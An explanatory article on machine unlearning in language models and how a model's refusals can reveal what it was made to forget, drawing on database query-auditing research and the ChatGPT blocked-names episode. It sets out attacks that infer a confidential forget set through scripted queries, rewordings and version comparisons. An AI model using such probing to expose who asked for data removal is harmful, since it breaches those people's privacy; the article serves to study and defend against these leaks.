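# How a language model's refusals and rewrites can reveal what it was made to forget

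## Forgetting, filtering and the two things that can leak

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained AI model behave as if it had never seen some part of its training data, such as one person's records or the text of a book. Researchers mostly judge unlearning by whether the model still outputs the removed material. Unlearning can also fail in a less obvious way, when the change in the model's behaviour reveals to an outsider what someone wanted removed.

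Suppose a clinic runs an assistant, built on a language model, over the treatment histories of 10,000 patients. The clinic removes the histories of 40 patients at their request, and the assistant then declines questions about those 40 but answers questions about the other patients. An employee types in a neighbour's name and gets a polite refusal. The employee sees no record but learns that the neighbour is one of the 40, because the assistant refuses questions about nobody else. For someone known to be a patient, the chance of being in that group was 0.4% before the question and is 100% after the refusal. An employee who didn't know the neighbour was a patient learns that too, since a stranger's name would have brought up "no such patient".

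How much this matters depends on why people ask for removal. Suppose 5% of all the clinic's patients have had psychiatric care, but 30 of the 40 on the removal list have. A single refusal then raises the employee's estimate of the chance that the neighbour has had psychiatric care from 5% to 75%. The employee could also identify all 40 people on the list by running a short script to ask about each of the 10,000 names.

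The worry also arises outside clinics. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) pairs a medical example much like this one with a legal assistant whose refusal to answer questions about Company A's pending acquisition of Company B more or less reveals the deal.

### Why a model has no record to delete

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of conversations and examples to shape how the model responds to people.

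So there is no row in a table to delete. OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators that its models do not store copies of the information they learned from, according to the *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wrote with three provincial regulators. That is a fair description of how the models work. One patient's history survives as tiny changes spread over billions of weights, which also hold everything else the model learned. But this is less reassuring for privacy, because those weights can still produce the history when someone asks for it.

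People want material removed from language models for several reasons. European privacy law gives individuals a right to have companies delete or correct their personal data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lets people request the correction or removal of false statements about themselves in ChatGPT's output, and the company will consider these requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), but that total covers deletion requests of all kinds, so we can't tell from it how many concerned a model's answers about a person. Authors and publishers want copyrighted text removed. Safety researchers would like to remove knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

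### Retrain, refuse or filter

The cleanest method is exact unlearning, in which the developer removes the forget set (the data the model is meant to forget) and retrains from the start. The new weights can't contain anything from the forget set because the model never trained on it. Researchers do this with small models to get a baseline for judging other methods. Developers of large commercial models don't want to repeat pre-training every time someone asks for their data to be removed. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible, and that it instead filters that person's information out of future training runs. For a new model trained from scratch, this has much the same effect as exact unlearning, but after a long delay.

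Refusal-based unlearning takes less compute. The developer trains the finished model a little further so that it refuses questions that touch on the forget set or replies that it doesn't know. Its behaviour on the remaining data, the retain set, is supposed to stay the same. Three methods are common in this literature, and they lead the model to give rather different responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers. For each forget-set question $q$ the trainer supplies the true answer $y^-$, marked as the worse one, and some form of "I don't know", $y^+$, marked as the better one. Write $r(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid q)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)$ for how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has raised the probability of answer $y$ compared with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Training then minimises

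$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+)-r(y^-)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the trainer chooses. The quantity falls as the refusal gains ground on the true answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up that draws $y^+$ from a pool of 100 refusal templates, to keep the model from settling on one stock phrase. For the clinic's curious employee, of course, a hundred ways of declining are still declining.

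Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the better answer. Up to a constant factor, it minimises $-\log\sigma(-\beta\, r(y^-))$, which makes the true answer less likely without training a replacement. The model then gives whatever answer is next most likely. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv, who in their test data was Moshe Ben-David. At a low-randomness setting, the NPO model answered "Amos Golan", the same wrong name that a model retrained without the data gave. A question about a renumbered bus route got a garbled line about debris. On open questions about hazardous biology, NPO produced gibberish. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to a multiple-choice test, the model picked it more than 90% of the time. Au and colleagues count NPO among the methods that train refusal, although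 its formula doesn't include a refusal. Whether an NPO model guesses or declines probably depends on the base model and the data.

LUNAR, the newest of these methods, works on the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a question. It redirects the activations for forget-set questions to the region where activations normally land when the model has no answer, so the model gives its ordinary "I don't know". According to Au and colleagues, the model then refuses a forgotten name in the same way as any unknown one. Of the three methods, LUNAR comes closest to looking like real ignorance. It would not solve the clinic's problem, because the model still answers questions about the other 9,960 patients.

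An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text before the user sees it and blocks or changes whatever matches a list. Developers use such filters for both memorised text and personal details. A filter is easy to extend when a new request comes in, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model has forgotten nothing. For models already in service, OpenAI handles deletion requests by adding the person's verified details to what it calls a "blocklist", which keeps them out of ChatGPT's responses. The Canadian regulators noted a gap in this process, because OpenAI acts only when it can verify that the details belong uniquely to the person asking, and it often cannot do so for someone with a common name.

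### What leaks, and to whom

Content leakage means that the system still gives out the forgotten information. Target leakage means that an observer can tell which information somebody chose to remove, even if its content stays hidden. The clinic's assistant has no content leakage and total target leakage. If the removal had failed, the reverse could have happened, with the assistant reciting all 40 histories on request and nobody able to tell those patients from the rest. Au and colleagues recovered forgotten questions from the pattern of refusals alone. They treat the two kinds of leakage as separate failures and point out that standard evaluations check only for content leakage.

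Unlearning methods have a poor record of keeping forgotten content from leaking. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, by sampling many answers to each question instead of taking only the most probable one. The share of forgotten questions for which an NPO model revealed the true answer rose from about 21% with one sample to 75% with 128, and most of the other methods they tested rose similarly. A model retrained without the invented authors also reached 62%, so much of this is lucky guessing. But even a perfect score on that test would not help the clinic's 40 patients, because the assistant already does not reveal their histories.

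The employee's task is usually called membership inference, which means deciding from a system's behaviour whether a given item was in its training set or in its forget set. In the clinic, a record in the forget set must also have been in the training set, since a record has to be in the data before anyone can remove it. The definition assumes that the observer already has a candidate item. Au and colleagues write that most earlier attacks on unlearned models do start from a specific example, a known question or a pool of candidates.

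Much also depends on what the observer can see. The employee sees only text, as customers of commercial services ordinarily do. Au and colleagues assume only this access, plus a limited number of repeat questions and a set of questions known to lie outside the forget set. Some interfaces also return the probability of each token, so an observer can notice that a true answer has a suspiciously low probability even when the text looks normal.

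An earlier version of the model is more useful to an observer than either. Anyone who still has access to it can ask both versions the same questions and look for the names on which their answers differ. Those differences show what the new version was made to forget, and the old version's answers still contain the information. The most powerful observer has the model's weights, which anyone can get once a developer publishes them for download. That person can ask unlimited questions, inspect the activations directly and, if the developer also published the earlier version, compare the two sets of weights number by number.

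### The names ChatGPT would not print

A situation similar to the clinic's occurred in public around the start of December 2024. Users found that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, law professors at Harvard and George Washington University. Giving ChatGPT the name backwards and asking it to read from right to left did not help. The list of affected names soon included Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

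The behaviour pointed to an output filter that matched exact names. ZME Science described how ChatGPT would write freely about "David de Rothschild" and crash only when it started typing "David Mayer". The software developer Willison (2024) added in *3rd December 2024* that the problem did not affect OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access its models, so the block sat in the consumer app, outside the model.

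People immediately began guessing who had asked for what. Some settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, and 404 Media counted five threads about the name on Reddit's conspiracy forum. Others suspected a removal request under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

In a statement to The Guardian, quoted by ZME Science, OpenAI said, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". By Tuesday, 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. OpenAI had confirmed that it had a tool for suppressing names and that this name should not have triggered it, but it did not explain why the name was there. De Rothschild denied ever asking for removal or having any contact with ChatGPT.

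The evidence for the other five names is uneven. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower. TechSpot reported that OpenAI eventually agreed to a filter. Turley had complained in a blog post about a sexual harassment claim that ChatGPT invented, but he told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that nobody had contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had posted publicly about using the GDPR's "right to be forgotten" on ChatGPT, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that his request led to the block.

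Nobody gave a good reason for the errors on Zittrain's and Faber's names. The New York Times cites work by both Zittrain and Turley in its copyright suit against OpenAI, so 404 Media tested whether the suit was the cause. Its reporters tried the names of other writers whose articles the suit cites and got no errors.

Journalists disagreed about how much anyone knew. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica traced the names to a hard-coded filter that began with the Hood settlement in April 2023. Techdirt dismissed this as the same speculation everyone else was offering, and Edwards defended his reporting in Techdirt's comments. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial colleagues later lent some support to the general picture. They named no one, but they mentioned false claims of sexual harassment and bribery in ChatGPT's output and found that OpenAI had dealt with such problems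 "reactively in certain cases".

Hood's case is close to solid, and Turley's and Scorza's are reasonable guesses. In all three, the useful information was already public, in news stories and old posts. People learned from the error message whose old posts to read. Where no such background existed, the same signal led them to the wrong man. He had asked for nothing but became the subject of conspiracy theories, so target leakage can also hurt people who were never targets.

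When Entrepreneur tried the names again after the fix, "David Mayer" produced an ordinary answer and the other five still produced errors. OpenAI has since changed its method, at least for well-known people. It told the Canadian regulators that it can now block specific personal details about a public figure without blocking the rest of ChatGPT's output about that person. Such a block is much harder to notice by accident than a chat that stops mid-sentence. But an observer who does find it would learn which detail the person wanted hidden, whereas in 2024 the most anyone could infer was that the person had complained.

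## What a denied database query reveals, and when it reveals nothing

Database researchers faced the clinic's problem long before anyone tried to make a language model forget. A hospital or census bureau may want to let outsiders ask for totals, averages and maximums without letting them work out any one person's value. One approach is query auditing, which puts a program called the auditor between the users and the data. The auditor answers each query exactly unless the answer would expose somebody's value, in which case it refuses.

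The auditor has to keep track of past queries, because answers that are harmless on their own can together reveal private data. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) gives an example with a table of sales commissions. A simple rule refuses any query that covers fewer than two records, so a user can't get Alice's domestic commission for the first quarter directly. But the user can ask for the total of all domestic commissions in that quarter, which is 2,500, and then for the total without Alice's, which is 1,700. The difference, 800, is Alice's commission. An auditor that kept track of past queries would refuse the second query.

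For totals, the auditor does this check with linear algebra. Every answered query gives an equation, such as $x_1+x_2+x_3=2500$, where each $x$ is one person's value. The auditor writes each equation as a row of ones and zeros, with one column per person, and simplifies the rows as one would to solve simultaneous equations. A row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere would let a user work out that person's value, so the auditor refuses any query that would produce one. Deng describes an early system, Audit Expert, that keeps the simplified rows from one query to the next, so a new query takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ people.

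Shmatikov, in the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*, distinguishes offline from online auditing. An offline auditor checks a finished list of queries and answers for a breach, while an online auditor has to approve or refuse each answer before it goes out. The obvious way to build an online auditor is to compute the true answer, run the offline check as if the user already had that answer, and refuse if the check finds a breach.

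### A refusal as good as an answer

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013), the journal version of a paper first presented in 2005, showed that the obvious design fails. For example, three people might have values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ that can be any real numbers. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, which doesn't determine anyone's value. The user then asks for the maximum of the same values, and the auditor refuses.

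The user can now work out all three values from the refusal. The maximum can't be below 5, because three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15. If it were above 5, say 7, the user would learn from the answer that somebody has a 7 but not who, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The maximum must therefore be 5, and three numbers no larger than 5 can add up to 15 only if all of them are 5. Answering truthfully would have revealed the same values, so by this point the auditor had no safe response.

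In a slide borrowed from Nissim, Shmatikov compares such refusals to Oliver North's at the hearings on the Iran-Contra arms deal, where North declined to answer, citing his constitutional rights. Listeners tend to assume that a witness who declines to answer has a reason, and a user whose query is denied knows exactly what the reason is.

Deng gives a medical example. Two of six patients have cancer, and the other four have flu, gastritis, a headache and pneumonia. The system has published the six names and the six diagnoses but not who has which. A user now asks about patients aged 40 to 50, who are Bob and Clark. The system would normally list the two names and their two diagnoses without matching them up. That leaves two possible diagnoses for each man, which is enough uncertainty to meet the example's privacy standard. Of the 11 possible pairs of diagnoses, only cancer and cancer would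 fail the standard, so if the system refuses, the user can infer that both men have cancer. Before the refusal, the chance of this was 1 in 15, if every matching of names to diagnoses was equally likely.

### From one refusal to a whole database

Denials can expose many people, even though three equal values are rare enough that a database owner might accept that risk. Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, notes that earlier research had overlooked the leak, and that an attacker could use some of the published auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data. Two attacks from Kenthapadi's work with Mishra and Nissim show how.

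The first attack uses only queries for maximums and assumes that everyone's value is different. The attacker divides the people into groups of four and asks for the maximum of each group. Suppose one group's answer is 10. The attacker drops one person at random and asks for the maximum of the remaining three. If the dropped person's value is 10, the true answer would be lower, and comparing the two answers would reveal that person's value. The auditor therefore refuses, and the attacker learns from the refusal that the dropped person's value is 10.

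This happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the auditor answers 10 again, and the attacker drops another person at random from the three. Now the chance of dropping the person with the 10 is one in three. After that only a pair is left, and the attacker has to stop, because the auditor always refuses a query about a single person. The chance of success for each group is

$$\frac14+\frac34\cdot\frac13=\frac12 .$$

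So the attacker learns one value out of four in half the groups, which is one eighth of the data. In a database of 10,000 people, that is about 1,250 exact values from fewer than 7,000 queries. These are also the highest values in their groups, so with salaries or debts they may well be the ones people most want to keep private.

The other attack does much worse damage, to data that consists only of zeros and ones. Suppose seven patients either have a diagnosis (1) or don't (0), and the true string is 1111000. Users can ask how many people in any chosen set have it. For two people, an answer of 0 or 2 exposes both, while an answer of 1 exposes neither. So the auditor answers when the two differ and refuses when they match. The attacker goes along the row asking about neighbours:

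| Query | Response | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | refused | $x_1=x_2$ |
| $x_2+x_3$ | refused | $x_2=x_3$ |
| $x_3+x_4$ | refused | $x_3=x_4$ |
| $x_4+x_5$ | 1 | $x_4\neq x_5$ |
| $x_5+x_6$ | refused | $x_5=x_6$ |
| $x_6+x_7$ | refused | $x_6=x_7$ |

There were 128 possible strings at the start, and each response halved the number, leaving 1111000 and its complement 0000111. To choose between them, the attacker asks for $x_2+x_3+x_6$, which is 2 for the first string and 1 for the second. The auditor allows the query because its only earlier answer, $x_4+x_5=1$, involves none of these three people, and a sum of 1 or 2 would not by itself determine anyone's value. It answers 2, and the attacker has the whole string after seven queries, five of which the auditor refused.

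The attack can't finish if all seven people have the same value, because the sum of any three values would then be 0 or 3 and the auditor would refuse the query. The attacker would still know that all seven match, and if the diagnosis is rare, it would be easy to guess that none of them has it.

### Hiding the rule, refusing at random, keeping better records

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the auditor's rule for refusing queries, which a database owner could try to keep secret. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the secret data, because some of the many people who build and operate it talk or change jobs. The attacker could also work out the rule. Someone who knows the diagnoses of a few relatives in the database can ask about them in pairs and notice that the auditor refuses exactly the pairs that match. The same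 applies to language models, where the attack by Au and colleagues needed no access to the unlearning implementation.

An auditor can make its refusals less revealing by also refusing some safe queries at random. Suppose it refuses every dangerous query and a random 10% of the safe ones. In the attack on groups of four, the chance that the dropped person holds the maximum is 25% before the auditor responds, or odds of 1 to 3. A refusal is ten times as likely if the query is dangerous as if it is safe. Multiplying the old odds by this likelihood ratio gives new odds of 10 to 3, or 77%. If the auditor instead refuses half of the safe queries, a refusal still raises the chance from 25% to 40%, and honest users lose half of the answers they could safely have had. The attacker learns nothing from a refusal only when the auditor refuses all the safe queries too.

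Random refusals also don't hide the information in an answer. In the attack on zeros and ones, an answer of 1 still proves that the two people differ. And if the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time, the attacker can repeat a query to find out whether it is dangerous, because only a dangerous query is refused every time. With a 50% refusal rate, a safe query is refused ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. The auditor can prevent this by always giving the same response to the same query, but the attacker can then ask different queries instead. For example, the responses about $x_1,x_2$ and $x_2,x_3$ determine whether $x_1$ equals $x_3$, and the attacker can check this by asking about $x_1,x_3$ directly.

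Shmatikov points out a more basic defect in the obvious auditor, which ignores its own refusals when it decides on later queries. In another example from Nissim, all values lie between 0 and 100, and learning one to within 1 counts as a breach. A user asks for $d_1+d_2$ and the auditor refuses, which it does only if both values are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The user then asks for $d_2+d_3$ and gets 50. Since $d_2$ can't be near 100, $d_1$ and $d_2$ must both be between 0 and 1, and $d_3$ between 49 and 50. An auditor that took into account what its first refusal revealed would have refused the second query too.

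*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) takes this approach, proposing an auditor that works out what each refusal discloses and uses that in later decisions, for mixtures of sum, maximum, minimum and other queries. In the case of the three fives, though, all the disclosure comes from a single refusal, so the auditor would have to consider what a refusal would disclose before refusing, rather than only recording it afterwards.

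### Refusals the user could have predicted

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed that the auditor should decide without looking at the data. Write $q_1,\dots,q_t$ for the queries so far, including the new one, and $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$ for the answers to the earlier ones. An auditor is simulatable if its decision on $q_t$ has the form

$$g\,(q_1,\dots,q_t;\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}) .$$

The function $g$ may also use the probability distribution the data were drawn from, if it is publicly known, but not the new answer $a_t$ or the data themselves.

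The user already has every input to $g$, so they could compute it themselves and predict each refusal before making the query. A refusal is equally probable under every dataset that fits the earlier answers, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 and the user's beliefs are unchanged. This also holds if the auditor's decision is partly random, as long as the chance of refusal doesn't depend on the data.

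Simulatability only ensures that refusals are harmless. An auditor that answers every query is simulatable but gives no privacy. To make the answers safe too, the auditor has to refuse whenever some dataset consistent with the past answers would make the true answer harmful, even if that is not the real dataset. For instance, after reporting that three values sum to 15, it always refuses to give their maximum, so the user can predict the refusal and learns nothing from it.

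For sums of unrestricted real numbers, the old linear-algebra auditor already meets the definition, because whether some combination of the equations isolates one person depends on who was in each query, not on the sums themselves. So the leak that Kenthapadi and colleagues found affected only auditors whose decisions depended on the data.

Maximums need more work because the new answer could be any real number, but Kenthapadi and colleagues found that the auditor only has to test a short list of values. The auditor takes the earlier queries that share at least one person with the new one and sorts their answers. If there are $l$ different answers, it tests $2l+1$ values: each of the answers, one number between each neighbouring pair, one below the lowest and one above the highest. These are enough because only the new answer's position among the old ones matters.

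For each test value, the auditor checks whether the value fits the past answers and whether it would expose anyone. Each person has an upper limit, which is the lowest answer among the queries that include them. According to Shmatikov's slides, a query exposes someone if exactly one of its members has an upper limit equal to the answer, because that person's value must then equal the answer.

In the group of four with a maximum of 10, suppose the attacker drops the fourth person and asks for the maximum of the other three. The auditor tests 9, 10 and 11 as possible answers. It can discard 11, which contradicts the first answer. An answer of 10 would expose nobody, but an answer of 9 would show that the first three people have at most 9, so the fourth must hold the 10. The auditor therefore refuses no matter who holds the 10, which defeats the attack. If the attacker drops two people instead,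 an answer of 9 would leave two candidates for the 10, so the auditor answers.

This strict rule is unworkable when every value is 0 or 1. Shmatikov notes that any sum query on such data could expose everyone it covers, since all their values might be 1. A simulatable auditor that refuses whenever a breach is possible would therefore refuse every query. The rule is also too lenient, because it counts a breach only when a user learns a value exactly, so it would allow a user to learn a salary to the nearest ten dollars.

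Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also proposed a definition based on probability. Divide the range of possible values into intervals. For every person $i$ and every interval $I$, the answers must not change the probability that the person's value lies in that interval by too large a factor:

$$1-\lambda\;\le\;\frac{\Pr(x_i\in I\mid \text{answers so far})}{\Pr(x_i\in I)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

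With $\lambda=0.2$, the factor must stay between 0.8 and 1.25. If there are ten equally likely intervals, each starts with a probability of 10%, which must still be between 8% and 12.5% after all the answers.

Their auditor for sums enforces this by sampling. Because it is not allowed to use the real data, it generates many random imaginary datasets that fit the past answers. (A dataset of $n$ values is a point in an $n$-dimensional box. Each answered sum restricts that point to a flat slice of the box, and the auditor generates datasets by taking a random walk within the region where all the slices overlap.) For each imaginary dataset, it computes the new query's answer, then uses further samples to estimate whether that answer would push any person's probabilities outside the permitted range. It refuses the query if this happens for more than a small fraction of the imaginary datasets.

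Suppose a query asks for the sum of two people's values, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A total of 50 would rule out the upper half of the range for both people, which changes the probabilities far too much. With the ten intervals and $\lambda=0.2$, only totals between about 98 and 102 are acceptable, and about 96% of the imaginary datasets give a total outside that range. The auditor therefore refuses every time, even if the real total is 100. A sum over thousands of people changes the probabilities for each of them very little, so the auditor usually answers it.

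Because the auditor doesn't check the real answer, it will also sometimes approve a query whose answer is one of the rare harmful ones, and then give that answer. The guarantee therefore only limits the probability of any breach over a number of queries that the database owner chooses in advance.

### What predictable refusals cost

A simulatable auditor refuses many queries it could safely answer. In the group of four, it always refuses to give the maximum value among three people, although the true answer is harmless three times out of four. In Deng's example, Bob and Clark's two diagnoses can be assigned in 15 equally likely ways, and the auditor has to refuse the query about them in all 15 to protect them in one. With the sum and maximum of three real numbers, almost every refusal is unnecessary, because three measured quantities are almost never exactly equal.

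Cruder rules based only on the size and overlap of queries are also simulatable, but they can soon make the auditor stop answering altogether. Deng describes an early rule that requires every query to cover at least $k$ people and any two queries to share at most $r$. If an attacker already knows $l$ values, the auditor has to stop answering at query number $(2k-(l+1))/r$. With $k=100$, $r=10$ and $l=1$, that is 19.8, so the auditor answers 19 queries and refuses the rest.

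The history also has to cover all users together, since two colleagues could each ask for one of the two numbers in Alice's subtraction. One person's queries can then cause another person's to be refused. Even the linear-algebra auditor can answer at most $n-1$ independent sums, because $n$ of them would determine all $n$ values, but in a large database that is still a lot of answers. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that auditing sums on large databases takes few refusals. The number of refusals therefore depends a lot on the kind of query, and totals over large groups need the fewest.

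Simulatable binding, proposed in 2008, is meant to recover some of the lost answers. It rests on the argument that preventing refusals from revealing anything about the data is sufficient for privacy but far from necessary. The auditor can let refusals reveal some information, provided it controls how much. It binds each dangerous case to some harmless ones and refuses in all of them, so the user can't tell which is real.

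In the group of four, the attacker might ask for the maximum value among the first three people. The auditor has to refuse if the fourth person holds the 10, and it could announce that it will also refuse if the third person does, but answer otherwise. A refusal then tells the attacker that the 10 belongs to the third or fourth person, and an answer that it belongs to the first or second. The attacker can't be certain of anyone's value, and the auditor now answers half the time instead of never. The auditor has to choose which cases to refuse together without looking at the data, because otherwise the choice would leak information too.

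In experiments, algorithms of this kind for sums and maximums gave more useful answers than simulatable auditing did. But their privacy protection is weaker in one respect. A refusal raises the chance that the fourth person holds the 10 from 25% to 50%, which is a breach under the probability-based definition with $\lambda=0.2$, but not if only certainty counts as one. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a later database paper, argues against security models that protect only against exact reconstruction, and for "full deniability" instead. It covers data in which public fields depend on sensitive ones, so hiding only the sensitive fields still leaks some of their contents.

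Auditing can also take a lot of computing time. Deng summarises the results for offline auditing, which is easier because all the answers are already known. If the queries are all sums of real numbers, or all maximums, the auditor can check for breaches efficiently. If the two are mixed, as in the example of the three fives, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast in every case as the database grows. Sums of zeros and ones are also hard to audit in general, although there is a fast method when people have a fixed order, such as by age, and each query covers consecutive people in that order.

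Shmatikov gives a small example of why zeros and ones are harder to check than real numbers. Suppose the answers are $x+y+w=1$, $y+z=1$ and $x+z=1$. Over the real numbers these equations have infinitely many solutions, and a check based on linear algebra would pass them as safe. But the last two equations make $x$ and $y$ equal, so $2x+w=1$. If every value is 0 or 1, then $x$ and $y$ must be 0 and $w$ and $z$ must be 1, so all four values are exposed.

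Shmatikov also describes a shortcut for such data. Nobody's value is exposed if, for each person, someone with the other value appears in exactly the same queries, because swapping their values would leave all the answers unchanged. An auditor can check this quickly, but only by using the real values, which makes its refusals leak information again.

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) advise against relying on query auditing because refusals can leak information and because it can be too hard to compute which queries to refuse. They favour differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers. An auditor could also lie instead of refusing.

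### When the list itself is the secret

Simulatable auditing works because the auditor can base its decisions on public information alone (the rule, the past queries and the past answers), without using the patients' secret values. When a language model has a confidential forget set, its refusals depend on the secret itself. The clinic's assistant bases its refusals on the list of 40 names, which is what the clinic wants to hide.

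A curious employee could predict the refusals only by already having the list, so no rule that treats people on the list differently from people off it can meet the definition of a simulatable auditor. The refusal about the neighbour carries no information only if it is equally probable whether or not the neighbour asked for removal. So if the assistant refuses in one case, it has to refuse in the other. Similarly, in the group of four, the auditor had to refuse whoever held the 10, and the refusal was unnecessary three times out of four. If the clinic refused questions about all 10,000 patients, 99.6% of the refusals would be unnecessary.

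A refusal reveals nothing about the forget set if the set is already public. If a developer announces that it has removed instructions for making nerve agents, everyone can predict that the model will decline to give them. The same would be true of a novel removed after its publisher won a well-known lawsuit. Refusals can reveal something when the request for removal is itself private, as with personal data, confidential deals and unpublicized settlements.

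The clinic is worse off than the database in one respect, because the employee needs only one question. Attacks on databases need some preparation, such as asking for a sum before the maximum or a group of four before the group of three, and the auditor can at least watch for these sequences. The assistant's decision doesn't depend on past questions at all, so keeping better records of them wouldn't help.

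Unlike an auditor, a trained model follows its rule imperfectly. Au and colleagues found that models sometimes refused questions about unrelated names for innocent reasons. A model that had learned to refuse questions about a link between two companies might also refuse questions about one of them and a third company. These stray refusals act much like the random ones a database owner might add on purpose. Both are weak against an attacker who rewords the question to see whether the refusals persist.

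It is much easier to reword a question for a language model than for a database. A simple database query specifies a set of people and an operation, so an auditor can tell whether two queries are the same by comparing them. In free text, "Where was author Evelyn Desmet born?" and "Can you mention the birthplace of Evelyn Desmet?" are the same question. Au and colleagues replaced the names in the TOFU benchmark's 4,000 questions with blanks, which left 3,606 differently worded templates. After a language model rewrote these in a standard form, only 74 distinct templates remained.

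A filter or a trained refusal has to recognise every wording of a question to respond consistently. If it misses some, the attacker gets the forgotten answer from one wording and a refusal from another, and the contrast strongly suggests that somebody wanted the answer removed. Dwork and Roth warn that if a query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether two queries together amount to a subtraction attack like the one on Alice's commission. They had formal database languages in mind, and ordinary English is much richer.

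## How many small signals add up to a reconstruction

The clinic's assistant has so far refused every question about the 40 removed patients and no question about anyone else. Real models are less consistent. Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of questions about the 40 and, by mistake, 1% of questions about the other 9,960. A single refusal then proves nothing, but the employee can ask several questions and combine the responses. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how:

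$$\frac{\Pr(\text{removed}\mid\text{response})}{\Pr(\text{not removed}\mid\text{response})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{removed})}{\Pr(\text{not removed})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{response}\mid\text{removed})}{\Pr(\text{response}\mid\text{not removed})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a refusal it is 0.95/0.01, or 95. The employee starts with odds of 40 to 9,960 that the neighbour is on the removal list, or 1 to 249. One refusal makes the odds 95 to 249, which is a chance of about 28%. A second refusal multiplies the odds by 95 again and takes the chance to 97%. (The clinic and its refusal rates are imaginary, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.)

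An answer is evidence against removal, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20, so a refusal followed by an answer leaves the chance at only 2%. Prior suspicion also matters a lot. If the employee already thought there was a 10% chance that the neighbour had asked for removal, one refusal would raise it to 91%.

The employee can do this for everyone with a script. If the employee asked one question about each of the 10,000 patients, the model would refuse for about 38 of the 40 removed patients and about 100 of the others. If the employee then asked a second question about those 138 people, the model would refuse again for about 37 of them, including 36 removed patients.

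Much weaker signals also add up. Suppose the clinic's engineers nearly fix the problem, so that the assistant refuses 2% of questions about removed patients and 1% of questions about others. A refusal now only doubles the odds that a patient is on the list, and an answer lowers them by about 1%. For a patient who really is on the list, raising the odds from 1:249 to even would take only about 1,400 questions on average.

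### Refusals with a common cause

Multiplying by 95 twice assumes that the refusals are independent, meaning that for a patient who is not on the list, one mistaken refusal does not make another more likely. This assumption may well be false. The assistant might confuse 100 patients with removed patients who have similar names, and refuse every question about them. The employee then learns nothing new from a second refusal, and the chance stays at 28% however many questions follow.

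In an intermediate case, half of the patients who get one mistaken refusal also get a second. The likelihood ratio of the second refusal is then 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the chance rises from 28% to 42%. An employee who overlooks the common cause would put it at 97%. With the 100 confused names, the same employee would list more than 130 people, most of whom never asked for anything.

### Recovering a database from wrong answers

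A database that adds errors to its answers gives an attacker similar evidence, since each answer is unreliable but the attacker can collect many. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors are not enough to protect the data.

In their setting there are $n$ people, each with a secret value of 0 or 1. The attacker knows who the people are and can ask how many in any chosen group have a 1. The system gives each count with an error of at most $E$. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, state two versions of the result:

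- If the attacker asks about all $2^n$ possible groups, any set of values that fits the answers is right for all but at most $4E$ people.
- If the attacker asks about randomly chosen groups, and the number of questions is a suitable multiple of $n$, a fast method finds values that are very likely to be right for all but about $E^2$ people, up to a constant factor.

With errors of up to 5% of $n$, the attacker in the slow version gets at least 80% of the values right. To see why, suppose a guess is wrong about more than $4E$ people. Then it either gives a 0 to more than $2E$ people who have a 1, or gives a 1 to more than $2E$ people who have a 0. For at least one of these groups, the guess's total differs from the true total by more than $2E$. The attacker asked about every group, and the true total is within $E$ of the reported count. The guess's total must then be more than $E$ away from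 that count, so the attacker rules the guess out.

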